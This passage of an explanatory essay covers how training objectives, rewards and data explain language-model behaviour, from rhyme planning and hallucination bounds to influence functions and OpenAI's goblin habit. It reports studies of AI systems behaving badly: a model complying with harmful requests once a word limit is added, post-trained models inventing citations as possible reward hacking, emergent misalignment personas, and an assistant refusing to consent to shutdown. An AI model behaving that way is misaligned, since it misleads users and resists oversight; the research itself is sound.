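If we know only that engineers trained the Pizza network to add on a 59-hour clock, we can predict its answers in normal use, but not which sums it gets wrong after someone removes all but one circle. From its mechanism, we can predict that the errors will occur where the two numbers lie nearly opposite each other. Similarly, anyone who knows that a network has the weights (2, 0) can predict its answer to every input, including inputs that never occurred in training.

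Researchers can sometimes discover such differences without looking inside a network, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. However, a behavioural test covers only the situations somebody thinks to try, and knowing the mechanism can suggest others. A developer who knew that an agent's decisions depended on the distance to the right-hand wall would have a reason to test it with the coin in the middle.

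A mechanistic account also has to hold up when researchers try to refute it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes falsifiability in its definition of the field. For example, Nanda and colleagues' account of the Clock passed their own tests in 2023, but by 2025 other researchers had good reasons to question some of its details.

Defenders of convergence can accept the need for such accounts. According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), Cao and Yamins themselves require a network used to explain the brain to match the brain's mechanism at some level of abstraction, not just reproduce its inputs and outputs.

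The main obstacle is the amount of work. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to analyse one small network with a single task. For large language models, researchers have traced only some parts of the computation, such as certain cases of planning ahead. Mechanistic research also relies on what *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms in networks that generalise. If Lillicrap and Kording's argument about balloons is right, large parts of a language model may have no short description, even if researchers can explain how the model adds numbers.

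## What next-token prediction does and does not explain about language models

The claim that a language model "only predicts the next token" is probably the most common explanation of a network by its training objective. People use it to explain factual mistakes, and also to argue that a chatbot can't plan, reason or understand. It can mean any of the following:

- The model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and software picks one.
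- Engineers trained the model by lowering its loss on next tokens.
- When the model runs, its internal computation is concerned only with the next token.
- The model can't do anything that takes more than guessing a likely next token.

The statement about output is true of the models behind nearly all chatbots. The statement about training is true of pre-training but incomplete for most models that people use. The other two claims, about mechanism and ability, need separate evidence.

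### One token at a time

Producing text one token at a time puts little constraint on how a model chooses each token. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that human speakers also produce one word at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". One part of the computation estimated the sum at about 92, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. The output would have been the same if the model had memorised the answer.

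The word "predicts" also becomes misleading after pre-training. In pre-training, the model's probabilities are forecasts of an actual next token, but reinforcement learning has no target text to forecast. If its updates raise the probability of opening with "Sorry" to 90%, that number doesn't estimate how often any document continues that way. Consistent with this, an OpenAI measurement reproduced by Kalai and colleagues shows that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pre-training but less well after reinforcement learning.

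Grzankowski and colleagues argue that further training a language model to answer questions and give advice changes what it is for. They compare this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner but became a toy after children started playing with it and its maker added colours and moulds. WD-40 is a good lubricant, but its manufacturer designed it to displace water and never reworked the basic product for lubrication, so Grzankowski and colleagues still consider it a water displacer. They also ask why anyone who reduces a model to a next-token predictor stops there, since one could equally call it a number cruncher. If the reason is that engineers adjusted its parameters to predict tokens, then adjusting them further to give good advice should count too.

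This is a reasonable argument about what to call a model, but it doesn't show what the model can do. WD-40 loosens rusty hinges regardless of its intended purpose, and a model trained to give medical advice may still give bad advice.

### The redescription fallacy

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner describe what they call the redescription fallacy, which is to argue that a model can't have some cognitive capacity because its operations are just statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. Their example is a piano, which is a collection of hammers that strike strings but can still produce harmony. Such an argument about a model works only with further evidence that a system of that kind can't have the capacity.

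Kalai and colleagues discuss trigram models, common in the 1980s, which predict each word from only the two words before it. Suppose a trigram model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". The two preceding words are "out of" in both cases, so the model must give "her mind" the same probability, q, in both. It is wrong about the woman with probability 1 − q and about the man with probability q, so its average error rate is one half whatever q is. A transformer doesn't have this limit because it can use attention to draw on the earlier "She" or "He". Both kinds of model predict the next word, so the limit comes from the trigram model's architecture.

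Writing one token at a time does not by itself explain some failures of modern models. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. One difficulty is that the model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which also writes one token at a time but learned to reason through reinforcement learning, spelled the word out and counted one D.

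Avoiding the fallacy doesn't establish that a model has a given ability, however. Millière and Buckner suggest starting with the null hypothesis that the model resembles Blockhead, and looking for evidence against it. Blockhead is a machine, imagined by the philosopher Ned Block in 1981, that answers every question by looking up a reply people wrote in advance. The training objective alone can't provide evidence against that hypothesis, because many different networks can reach the same loss.

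### What sceptics can fairly claim

Some people use the phrase without committing the fallacy. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan, whom Grzankowski and colleagues quote, calls next-token prediction "an engineering fact" about what language models do. He finds it noteworthy that this is enough to solve reasoning problems the models haven't seen before. He uses the phrase to describe how the models work, without implying a limit on their abilities.

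In 2021, the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". Grzankowski and colleagues summarise this view as the claim that a model produces strings that people can interpret but does not know what they mean. They point out that this is separate from the claim that models predict the next token. A next-word predictor could in principle use meanings, and real parrots imitate sounds without predicting words.

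Sceptics can reasonably argue that a language model's fluency is weak evidence of understanding. The pre-training loss falls whenever the model's probabilities get closer to those of human text, whatever computation produces them. People who understood their subject wrote much of that text, so a well-trained model will write as if it understood, whether or not it does. But sceptics can't cite the loss as evidence that understanding is absent, because the loss would fall in the same way if the model's computation did involve understanding.

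### Why a next-token loss can train a model to look ahead

One might expect a loss on the next token to produce a model that considers only the next token. But the loss for a document is a sum over all its tokens:

L = L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T

Here L_t is the cross-entropy loss for the prediction made at position t. Through attention, an activation h at position s can affect the loss at s and at every later position, so its derivative is

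∂L/∂h = ∂L_s/∂h + ∂L_{s+1}/∂h + … + ∂L_T/∂h

Backpropagation carries the errors on later tokens back through attention to the hidden state h at position s. Although h can't depend on later tokens when the model runs, training changes the weights that compute h to make it more useful overall, including for predictions much further on.

For example, suppose h is an activation at the line break in a couplet, and attention later adds 0.5h to the logit of the rhyme "rabbit". If the model gives "rabbit" a probability of 20% and the text ends with "rabbit", the derivative of the loss on that word with respect to its logit is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The derivative with respect to h is −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4. Suppose a larger h would also make the prediction immediately after the line break slightly worse, with a derivative of +0.1. The total is −0.3, so the update increases h, which makes the prediction of the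 next token slightly worse but improves the prediction of the rhyme several words later.

Anticipating later words can lower a model's loss even on the next word alone. Poets often choose a rhyme and write towards it, so a model that anticipates the rhyme can better predict the words in the middle of the line.

During pre-training, the text is fixed, so a model cannot lower its loss by steering a line towards words that are easier for it to predict. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the first words of an answer affect which words the model writes later, and the reward can depend on all of them.

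### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

This mathematics allows a model to plan but doesn't show that any model does. Lindsey and colleagues looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku by giving it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it followed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected it to improvise, writing most of the line before choosing a word that rhymed and made sense.

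To find out, they trained a replacement model that approximates part of Haiku's computation with 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They then traced which features had contributed to "rabbit". Important ones were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which later made the final word more probable. The "rabbit" features also made the word "like" more probable in the middle of the line, which set up the comparison with a rabbit.

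The researchers tested this account by changing activations in Haiku. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also added a feature for "green", which didn't rhyme, after a first line about the silver moon and its gentle light, and the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." When they added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. In the carrot poem, the intervention affected the last word only if they made it at the line break.

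These interventions are the strongest evidence. A feature could represent the upcoming rhyme without influencing the output, but changing these features made the model rewrite the whole line to reach the new ending.

The study has several limits:

- The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the replacement model may lack the necessary features.
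- The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases.
- The replacement model copies Haiku's attention patterns without explaining them, and reproduces the rest of the computation imperfectly.

These limits matter a great deal for estimating how often models plan, but much less for establishing whether a model that writes one token at a time can plan at all, because one good example is enough to show that it can. Haiku had also received further training after pre-training, so the study can't show that the next-token loss alone produced the planning. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) describe the Haiku study as qualitative and propose much simpler tests, which they apply to both rhymes and question answering. Such tests should make models easier to compare.

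### Predicting errors on a cipher

The next-token objective is more useful for predicting which mistakes a model will make. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) asked what habits a language model would tend to develop from the problem it has to solve in training. They described this problem by its task, its training text and the model's architecture.

Probability matters for predicting the next word of a web page, and McCoy and colleagues predicted that it would also affect language models' accuracy in tasks where it should be irrelevant, such as reversing a list. The journal version of their paper, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped by the problem they are trained to solve*, compares such effects to human back pain, a quirk that comes from using a body for something other than what it adapted to.

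One test in "Embers of Autoregression" used a simple cipher. In rot-13, for example, each letter moves 13 places along the alphabet, so "stay" becomes "fgnl". A program that applies the fixed decoding rule does equally well on any text. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was improbable.

A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has to decode "fynl", which stands for "slay", and its imperfect reading of the letters favours "slay" over "stay" by 20 to 1. If "stay" is 100 times as common in that context, combining the two makes "stay" more likely by 5 to 1, so the model answers incorrectly. If the message had been "fgnl", which stands for "stay", the letters and the word's frequency would both have favoured the right answer. A model that read the letters perfectly would not need word frequencies.

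These figures are from 2023 and don't show how well current models decode ciphers. In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks. But it was still more accurate, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the answer was probable text. Training for reasoning had reduced the effect of pre-training in that model without removing it.

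McCoy and colleagues find it remarkable that a system trained to predict words can decode rot-13 at all, and they don't think their approach only belittles language models.

### A lower bound on invented facts

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Researchers call such confident, plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on how often a model will produce them after pre-training, even if its training text contains no errors.

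Their argument starts with an easier task than writing, which is to tell valid statements from errors. Suppose we mix real training text and random errors half and half. We then use the language model as a test, and call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The misclassification rate is how often this test is wrong. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

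Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The term δ compares the total probability of the statements above the threshold according to the model with their total probability in the real text, and is the size of the difference. Both kinds of mistake in the test lead to errors in the model's writing:

- If the test accepts an error, the model must give that error a probability above 1/|E|. If it accepts 10% of all possible errors, the model therefore writes one of them at least 10% of the time.
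- If the test rejects valid statements, some of the real text's probability lies below the threshold. When δ is small, the model puts about as much of its own probability there. Valid statements can take up at most |V|/|E| of this, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the rest goes to errors.

Suppose the model has never seen a person's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the test rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date has half the weight in the test, so the misclassification rate is one half. The lower bound on the model's error rate is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

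A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. If the real text always gives the date, the bound allows this because the model's δ is 1. Pre-training discourages such a model, since giving the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability raises the cross-entropy loss. The slope of the loss as those probabilities are rescaled equals δ, so training that reaches a minimum will make δ small, provided the network can represent such a rescaling.

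The bound gives a more specific prediction for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method of using the things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

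error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates and δ at 0, the bound is 7.7% for a million examples and 18.0% for a hundred million. The simple version is therefore a good approximation only for a large body of text. It also fits a familiar contrast, since models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, and training text mentions those many times.

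### Assumptions and replies

This result assumes that the correct answers are random and unrelated to each other, so a model can't work out one birthday from another. It also assumes that each answer can be written in only one way and that the training text has no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect models trained on real text, which contains errors, to have a higher error rate.

The proof applies to any model that closely fits the distribution of its training text, whether or not it predicts one token at a time. "It makes up birthdays because it predicts one token at a time" is therefore a poor summary. The objective encourages errors because it trains the model to imitate the range of statements in the text, including specific facts that the model had too little evidence to learn.

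An earlier bound, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover prompts, or answers such as "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of that bound is uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen facts. A further assumption about how probable different facts are removes this problem. *Innovation* also derives new lower bounds to complement the old ones.

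OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that the result does not prove chatbots will always make things up, because a model can decline to answer. For example, a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. But *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, which would seem to include "I don't know".

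### Scoring that rewards a guess

Later training could in principle teach a model to admit when it doesn't know. But Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist largely because of how developers score models. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores 0. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined scored answers only as right or wrong.

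One proposal is to state a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and "I don't know" scores 0, the expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 at 60% confidence. At 80% confidence it is +0.2, and the break-even point is 75%.

The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), adds an experiment on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered factual questions twice and abstained when its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this method reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared mainly about accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the method improved every model's score. With no penalty, where abstaining makes no sense, a variant that picked the better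 of the two answers also helped. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

The experiment shows how scoring affects a developer's choice between two methods. It doesn't show that ordinary scoring caused these models to guess, because Kalai and colleagues changed the questions, not the training. Their causal claim is that developers select data, architectures and training methods partly by such scores. That is plausible, but a company's choice between methods is a less direct cause than a reward used in a gradient update.

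Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs of an incentive to invent sources. He compared open models before and after post-training, the stages that turn a pre-trained model into an assistant, on 900 questions. Post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations also increased invention sharply in the post-trained versions but not in most of the base models. In the main analysis of twelve models, the effect of asking was 47.8 percentage points larger in the post-trained versions.

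This suggests that pre-training isn't the whole explanation for fake citations. It doesn't contradict the lower bound, which concerns errors in text that resembles the training text, not how often a model offers a source on request. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase invention most where it was most tempting, but it didn't. He also accepts that post-trained models may be better at following an instruction to cite something. His answer to the question in his title is "possibly, but not proven".

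### Predicting errors without knowing the mechanism

McCoy et al. and Kalai et al. each predicted a pattern of errors from the pre-training objective, without looking inside a model. Explanation by objective succeeds here because the predictions hold for any computation that fits the training text well enough, or that retains the tendencies such fitting encourages.

A model's failure to decode improbable messages doesn't show which computation caused the errors. The model may decode some letters poorly and fill the gaps with likely words. Or it may decode every letter correctly, and a later part of the network may then replace an odd word with a common one. Finding the correct word in the activations before the model gives the wrong answer would support the second possibility.

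Lindsey and colleagues found part of a mechanism behind invented facts in Haiku. Features that represent being unable to answer are active by default when the model acts as an assistant, and features for familiar people and things suppress them. In one case, the model invented an answer when asked to name a paper by a researcher. It apparently recognised the researcher's name, which suppressed the default, but couldn't name a paper by that person. The lower bound predicts errors on facts that appear once in the training text. The mechanism suggests more specifically that, if a model lacks the same fact about two people, it will be more likely to invent an answer about the one whose name it recognises.

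## Tracing a behaviour to a particular reward or to training data

A general result about errors, like the lower bound on invented birthdays, can't explain why one particular model has one particular habit. To explain that, someone has to connect the habit to a reward, a dataset or an update in that model's own history. An attribution is a tested claim that the habit would have been absent or weaker without that cause. The direct test is to train the model again without the suspected cause, keep everything else the same and compare:

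effect = rate of the behaviour with the signal − rate without it

If an assistant apologises in 30% of its replies, and a copy trained without the raters' scores apologises in 12%, the scores account for 18 of those 30 percentage points.

Removing one cause at a time can be misleading if several causes would each have been enough. Suppose the assistant would apologise in 30% of replies after training with both contrite examples and contrite raters, in 28% with either alone, and in 5% with neither. Removing either one lowers the rate by only 2 points, although together they account for 25.

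### A harmful habit traced by retraining

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, ran such a test on OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They compared checkpoints from before and after a stage of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

After DPO, the model still refused plain harmful requests, but it sometimes complied when the request included a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. It complied in 7.63% of responses to 120 such prompts, while the earlier checkpoint almost never did. Comparing the checkpoints therefore traces the behaviour to the DPO stage, but not to particular examples among the 378,341 pairs of answers used in that stage.

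To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri ran harmful answers and refusals through the earlier checkpoint and took the difference between their average activations. They did the same for the preferred and rejected answer in every training pair. A pair ranked highly if its difference pointed in nearly the same direction as the difference between harmful answers and refusals. They then changed the data and repeated the DPO stage.

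| Change to the training pairs | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| none | 7.63% |
| remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.67% |
| remove the 30,000 pairs ranked highest by activations | 2.86% |
| remove the 30,000 pairs ranked highest by gradients | 5.78% |
| swap preferred and rejected answers in 30,000 random pairs | 4.96% |
| swap them in the 30,000 pairs ranked highest by activations | 1.66% |

Removing or swapping any 30,000 pairs may change the model, so the comparison with random pairs matters. The highly ranked pairs still clearly contributed to the habit. Many of them contained a harmful request for which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. GPT-4o had graded the answers, so its errors became part of the objective. The retraining doesn't explain why a word limit should affect whether the model refuses or complies.

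When Xiao and Aranguri removed only 3,000 pairs, ranking pairs by gradients and ranking them by a language model's toxicity judgements each reduced the habit more than the activation method did. The reported error margins cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. Removing 3,000, 12,000 or 30,000 random pairs gave rates between 6.67% and 8.18%, so a difference of about one percentage point may mean little.

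Few researchers can do this kind of work, because it requires the training data, the training code and the intermediate checkpoints. Xiao and Aranguri say that OLMo is the only recent, competitive open model family with all of these. For most commercial models, only the company could run the test, and it would have to repeat an expensive stage of training. Testing each of OLMo's pairs separately would take 378,341 runs, so researchers usually rely on estimates.

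### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the result of retraining from the gradients of a model that has already been trained. Suppose the weights θ* minimise J, the average loss over N examples. Now add an example z to the objective with a small weight ε. At the new minimum the gradient is zero:

∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

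H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how the derivative for each weight changes when any other weight changes. If f measures a behaviour, such as the log-probability of an apology, the chain rule gives

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Adding one copy of z corresponds to ε = 1/N, and removing one to ε = −1/N. Without H⁻¹, the formula would only compare two gradients, to see whether training on z moves the weights in a direction that changes the behaviour. H⁻¹ corrects for the other examples, whose combined loss rises more for some weight changes than for others.

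The estimate is a first-order approximation, so it is accurate only for small changes. Suppose a model is a single number, trained to be close to four values whose average is 10, with half the squared error as its loss, so that H is 1. If we add a fifth value of 20, the formula predicts that the number will rise by (20 − 10)/4 = 2.5. Retraining would raise it to 12, the new average, so the true rise is 2. With 1,000 original values instead of four, the predicted rise is 0.01 and the true rise is 0.00999.

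The Hessian is also enormous. According to *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026), inverting it takes storage proportional to the square of the number of parameters and computation proportional to the cube. For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries, which at two bytes each would fill two million one-terabyte drives. K-FAC, a common approximation, treats each weight matrix separately and replaces its part of the Hessian with two much smaller tables. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, K-FAC stores about 34 million numbers instead of 280 trillion.

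In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues used a refined version of K-FAC to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one example, an assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the most influential passages included a scene in which the computer Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay, and another about a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues concluded that such role-playing comes from imitation rather than sophisticated planning.

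This is useful evidence about pre-training, but it can't show whether later rewards encouraged the reply, because a fine-tuned assistant wrote the reply and the calculations used models that had only been pre-trained. Influence was also spread over many passages, so deleting a handful would probably not remove the behaviour.

Grosse and colleagues warn that influence functions often match the results of actual retraining poorly. One reason is underdetermination. In the earlier network whose two weights must add up to 2, every entry of the Hessian is 2, so it has no inverse, and there is no single minimum to follow as the data change. Grosse and colleagues therefore instead estimate how the finished network would change if someone lowered its loss on the extra example while penalising changes to its weights and its other outputs. They expect this estimate to miss large reorganisations during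 training, like the one in which a network replaced memorised sums with circles.

### Projecting data onto a trait

A cheaper method compares training data with directions in the model's activations. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. As Lambert explains, the procedure starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language, such as flattery, and collects activations from answers that show the trait and answers that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

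v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

Adding v to the activations while the model runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. To predict how training on a dataset will affect the trait, a researcher can run the dataset's answers through the model and measure how far their activations lie in the direction of v, which is called their projection. Suppose activations had only two numbers and v was (0.6, 0.8). An answer with the activation (2, 1) would have a projection of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and one with (−1, 1) would have a projection of 0.2. Training on answers like the first should strengthen the trait more. Xiao and Aranguri report that Chen, Arditi and colleagues found strong correlations between these projections and changes in behaviour after fine-tuning.

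Developers can use the projections to flag data before they train on it. But a correlation doesn't prove that removing the flagged answers would have prevented the change, which is why Xiao and Aranguri retrained their model. The method also finds only traits that somebody has thought to describe.

A dataset can strengthen a trait that the model first learned from other data. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that persona directions form early in pre-training and still steer the model after post-training. In this account, post-training mostly changes how strongly the model expresses a persona it already had.

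In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such personas in pre-training text. In models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, they identified internal features that the fine-tuning had strengthened. Artificially activating individual features in well-behaved models produced misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases, so the features affect behaviour. The researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found many stories about villains and domination. But to show that the stories taught the model those features, someone would have to repeat the pre-training without the stories.

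### When the model writes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, the training data are not fixed in advance. If an engineer removes one early answer, the next update changes, and the model then writes different answers for all the later updates.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoided this problem by studying one round of PPO at a time, since the batch is fixed within a round. They scored each recorded action by how closely its gradient aligned with the gradient of the behaviour they wanted to explain. In a driving simulation, they studied a car's habit of slowing down behind another vehicle. Early in training, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, in almost any situation. Later, most of the influential records came from situations in which the car was close behind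 another. The habit was therefore first reinforced partly by records from situations quite unlike the one in which the researchers measured it.

*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis over several rounds. It defines a sample's effect as the change in the final policy if that sample had been left out of one update and training had then continued with freshly collected data. Its formula estimates this effect by carrying a small change in the weights forward through the later updates, including that change's effect on the data collected.

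In tests on two simulated robots over two consecutive rounds, the estimates had correlations of only 0.19 and 0.22 with the results of real retraining, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a simpler method that compares gradients. Leaving out the effect on later data made almost no difference, though this might not hold over longer training.

Even such weak estimates were useful for filtering. By discarding samples that appeared harmful, Liu and colleagues reached the same performance with 42.8% fewer rollouts (recorded attempts by the policy) on average. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies a similar filter to language models. Filtering can work despite many mistakes about individual samples, as long as it removes more harmful samples than useful ones. Claiming that a particular answer taught a model a particular habit requires more accurate estimates.

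A researcher can test whether gradient methods find the answers that caused a habit only if the cause is already known. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, therefore trained a habit into a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model first learned to associate the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT" through a little fine-tuning. During GRPO training, some answers containing "QZXBT" then received a bonus. In an earlier, closely matched set-up, removing the answers that had received a bonus and retraining reduced the habit by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other answers had no effect.

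The gradient methods picked out answers with a bonus more than four times as often as chance, but ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, without reference to "QZXBT", did about as well. GRPO produces an update only when the scores within a group differ. The bonus made them differ, so steps with a bonus tended to have larger gradients, whatever the bonus was for. Among the early steps that had produced an update, every method performed close to chance.

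Nautiyal then scored individual answers newly generated from a saved checkpoint. After adjusting for each answer's fluency, the results varied between training runs, and even between two sets of answers from the same checkpoint. The gradients for the "QZXBT" tokens alone did align with the habit in all three runs, so methods that score tokens rather than whole answers may work better. The study covers only one small model and one artificial habit, so gradient methods could be more reliable elsewhere.

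The strength of the planted habit also varied. In three runs with identical settings, the model produced "QZXBT" in response to 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. So if a company trained one model with a reward and one without, random variation alone could make them behave very differently. A convincing test needs several runs with the reward and several without.

### Where OpenAI's goblins came from

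OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, which nobody had intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward that the company had designed to encourage a playful style. The investigation combined several of the methods above with a direct comparison of rewards.

The first evidence was that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%, after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. This suggests that something about the new model was responsible, though much else differs between two releases, including what users ask. OpenAI also checked these words because a safety researcher had already noticed them, which weakens the evidence, since some words in any large vocabulary will rise by chance.

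After GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that the mentions of goblins were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly.

The concentration of goblin mentions under the Nerdy personality links the habit to that personality, but doesn't show that a reward caused it. Choosing Nerdy added a system prompt that asked for "playful use of language", and the people who chose it may also have asked about different things. Either the prompt or the questions could have produced extra goblins without any special training. OpenAI could test whether the reward contributed by giving the same prompt and questions to a model trained without the Nerdy reward.

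OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the scores of answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned a goblin or gremlin with those of answers to the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

This is the most direct evidence for the reward's role, because updates depend on such differences in score. It doesn't establish that the creatures themselves raised the score. The answers with goblins may have been livelier throughout, and the goblins may have spread along with the liveliness, as the apologies did with corrections. OpenAI could test this by replacing each creature with a plain word and scoring the answer again.

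The 76.2% figure is also hard to assess because OpenAI doesn't report the number of datasets or the size of the differences. If there were 21 datasets, for example, 76.2% would be 16 of them. Tossing a coin 21 times would produce at least 16 heads about once in 75 attempts. That would be fairly strong evidence if the reward were the only one examined and had been chosen in advance, but weaker if it were singled out because it stood out among many.

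The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblins also appeared without it. OpenAI measured how often goblins appeared with and without the prompt during training, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. Shared weights could explain this. In the earlier network with three weights, raising only the shared weight by 1 multiplies the odds of the habit by 2.7 in both contexts. When a habit is rare, its rate rises by almost the same factor as its odds, whether that rate starts at 1% or 0.01%.

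*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) suggests that such spread is fairly regular, since the rate at which a fine-tuned model shows a trait in the training domain often predicts its rate in other domains. But two rates can rise together because of a common cause. Another reward in the same training run, or creatures in other training data, could have made goblins more common both with and without the prompt. OpenAI would need to repeat the run without the Nerdy reward to rule this out.

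OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward favours some answers that mention creatures, the model writes more such answers, and these become fine-tuning data. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

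The loop is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't say how many examples there were or how many came from earlier models. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may have affected it directly as well.

OpenAI's remedies don't settle where the habit came from either. Mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 after the company retired the personality in March 2026, but they would be expected to fall once users could no longer select its prompt, even if the weights had stayed the same. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction that, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons". The instruction suppresses the habit but doesn't show its source. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered out data with creature words. If a later model mentions fewer goblins, the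 two changes together could explain the drop, but the drop wouldn't show how much each contributed.

OpenAI reports no controlled retraining. A suitable experiment would train the model with and without the Nerdy reward, and with and without the creature examples, repeating each of the four combinations several times. The existing evidence makes the reward a likely cause of the habit, but it doesn't show how many of the goblins would have appeared without it. OpenAI also doesn't explain why a reward for a nerdy style favoured creatures, or what computation in the model produces the references to them.

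### A preference hidden in numbers

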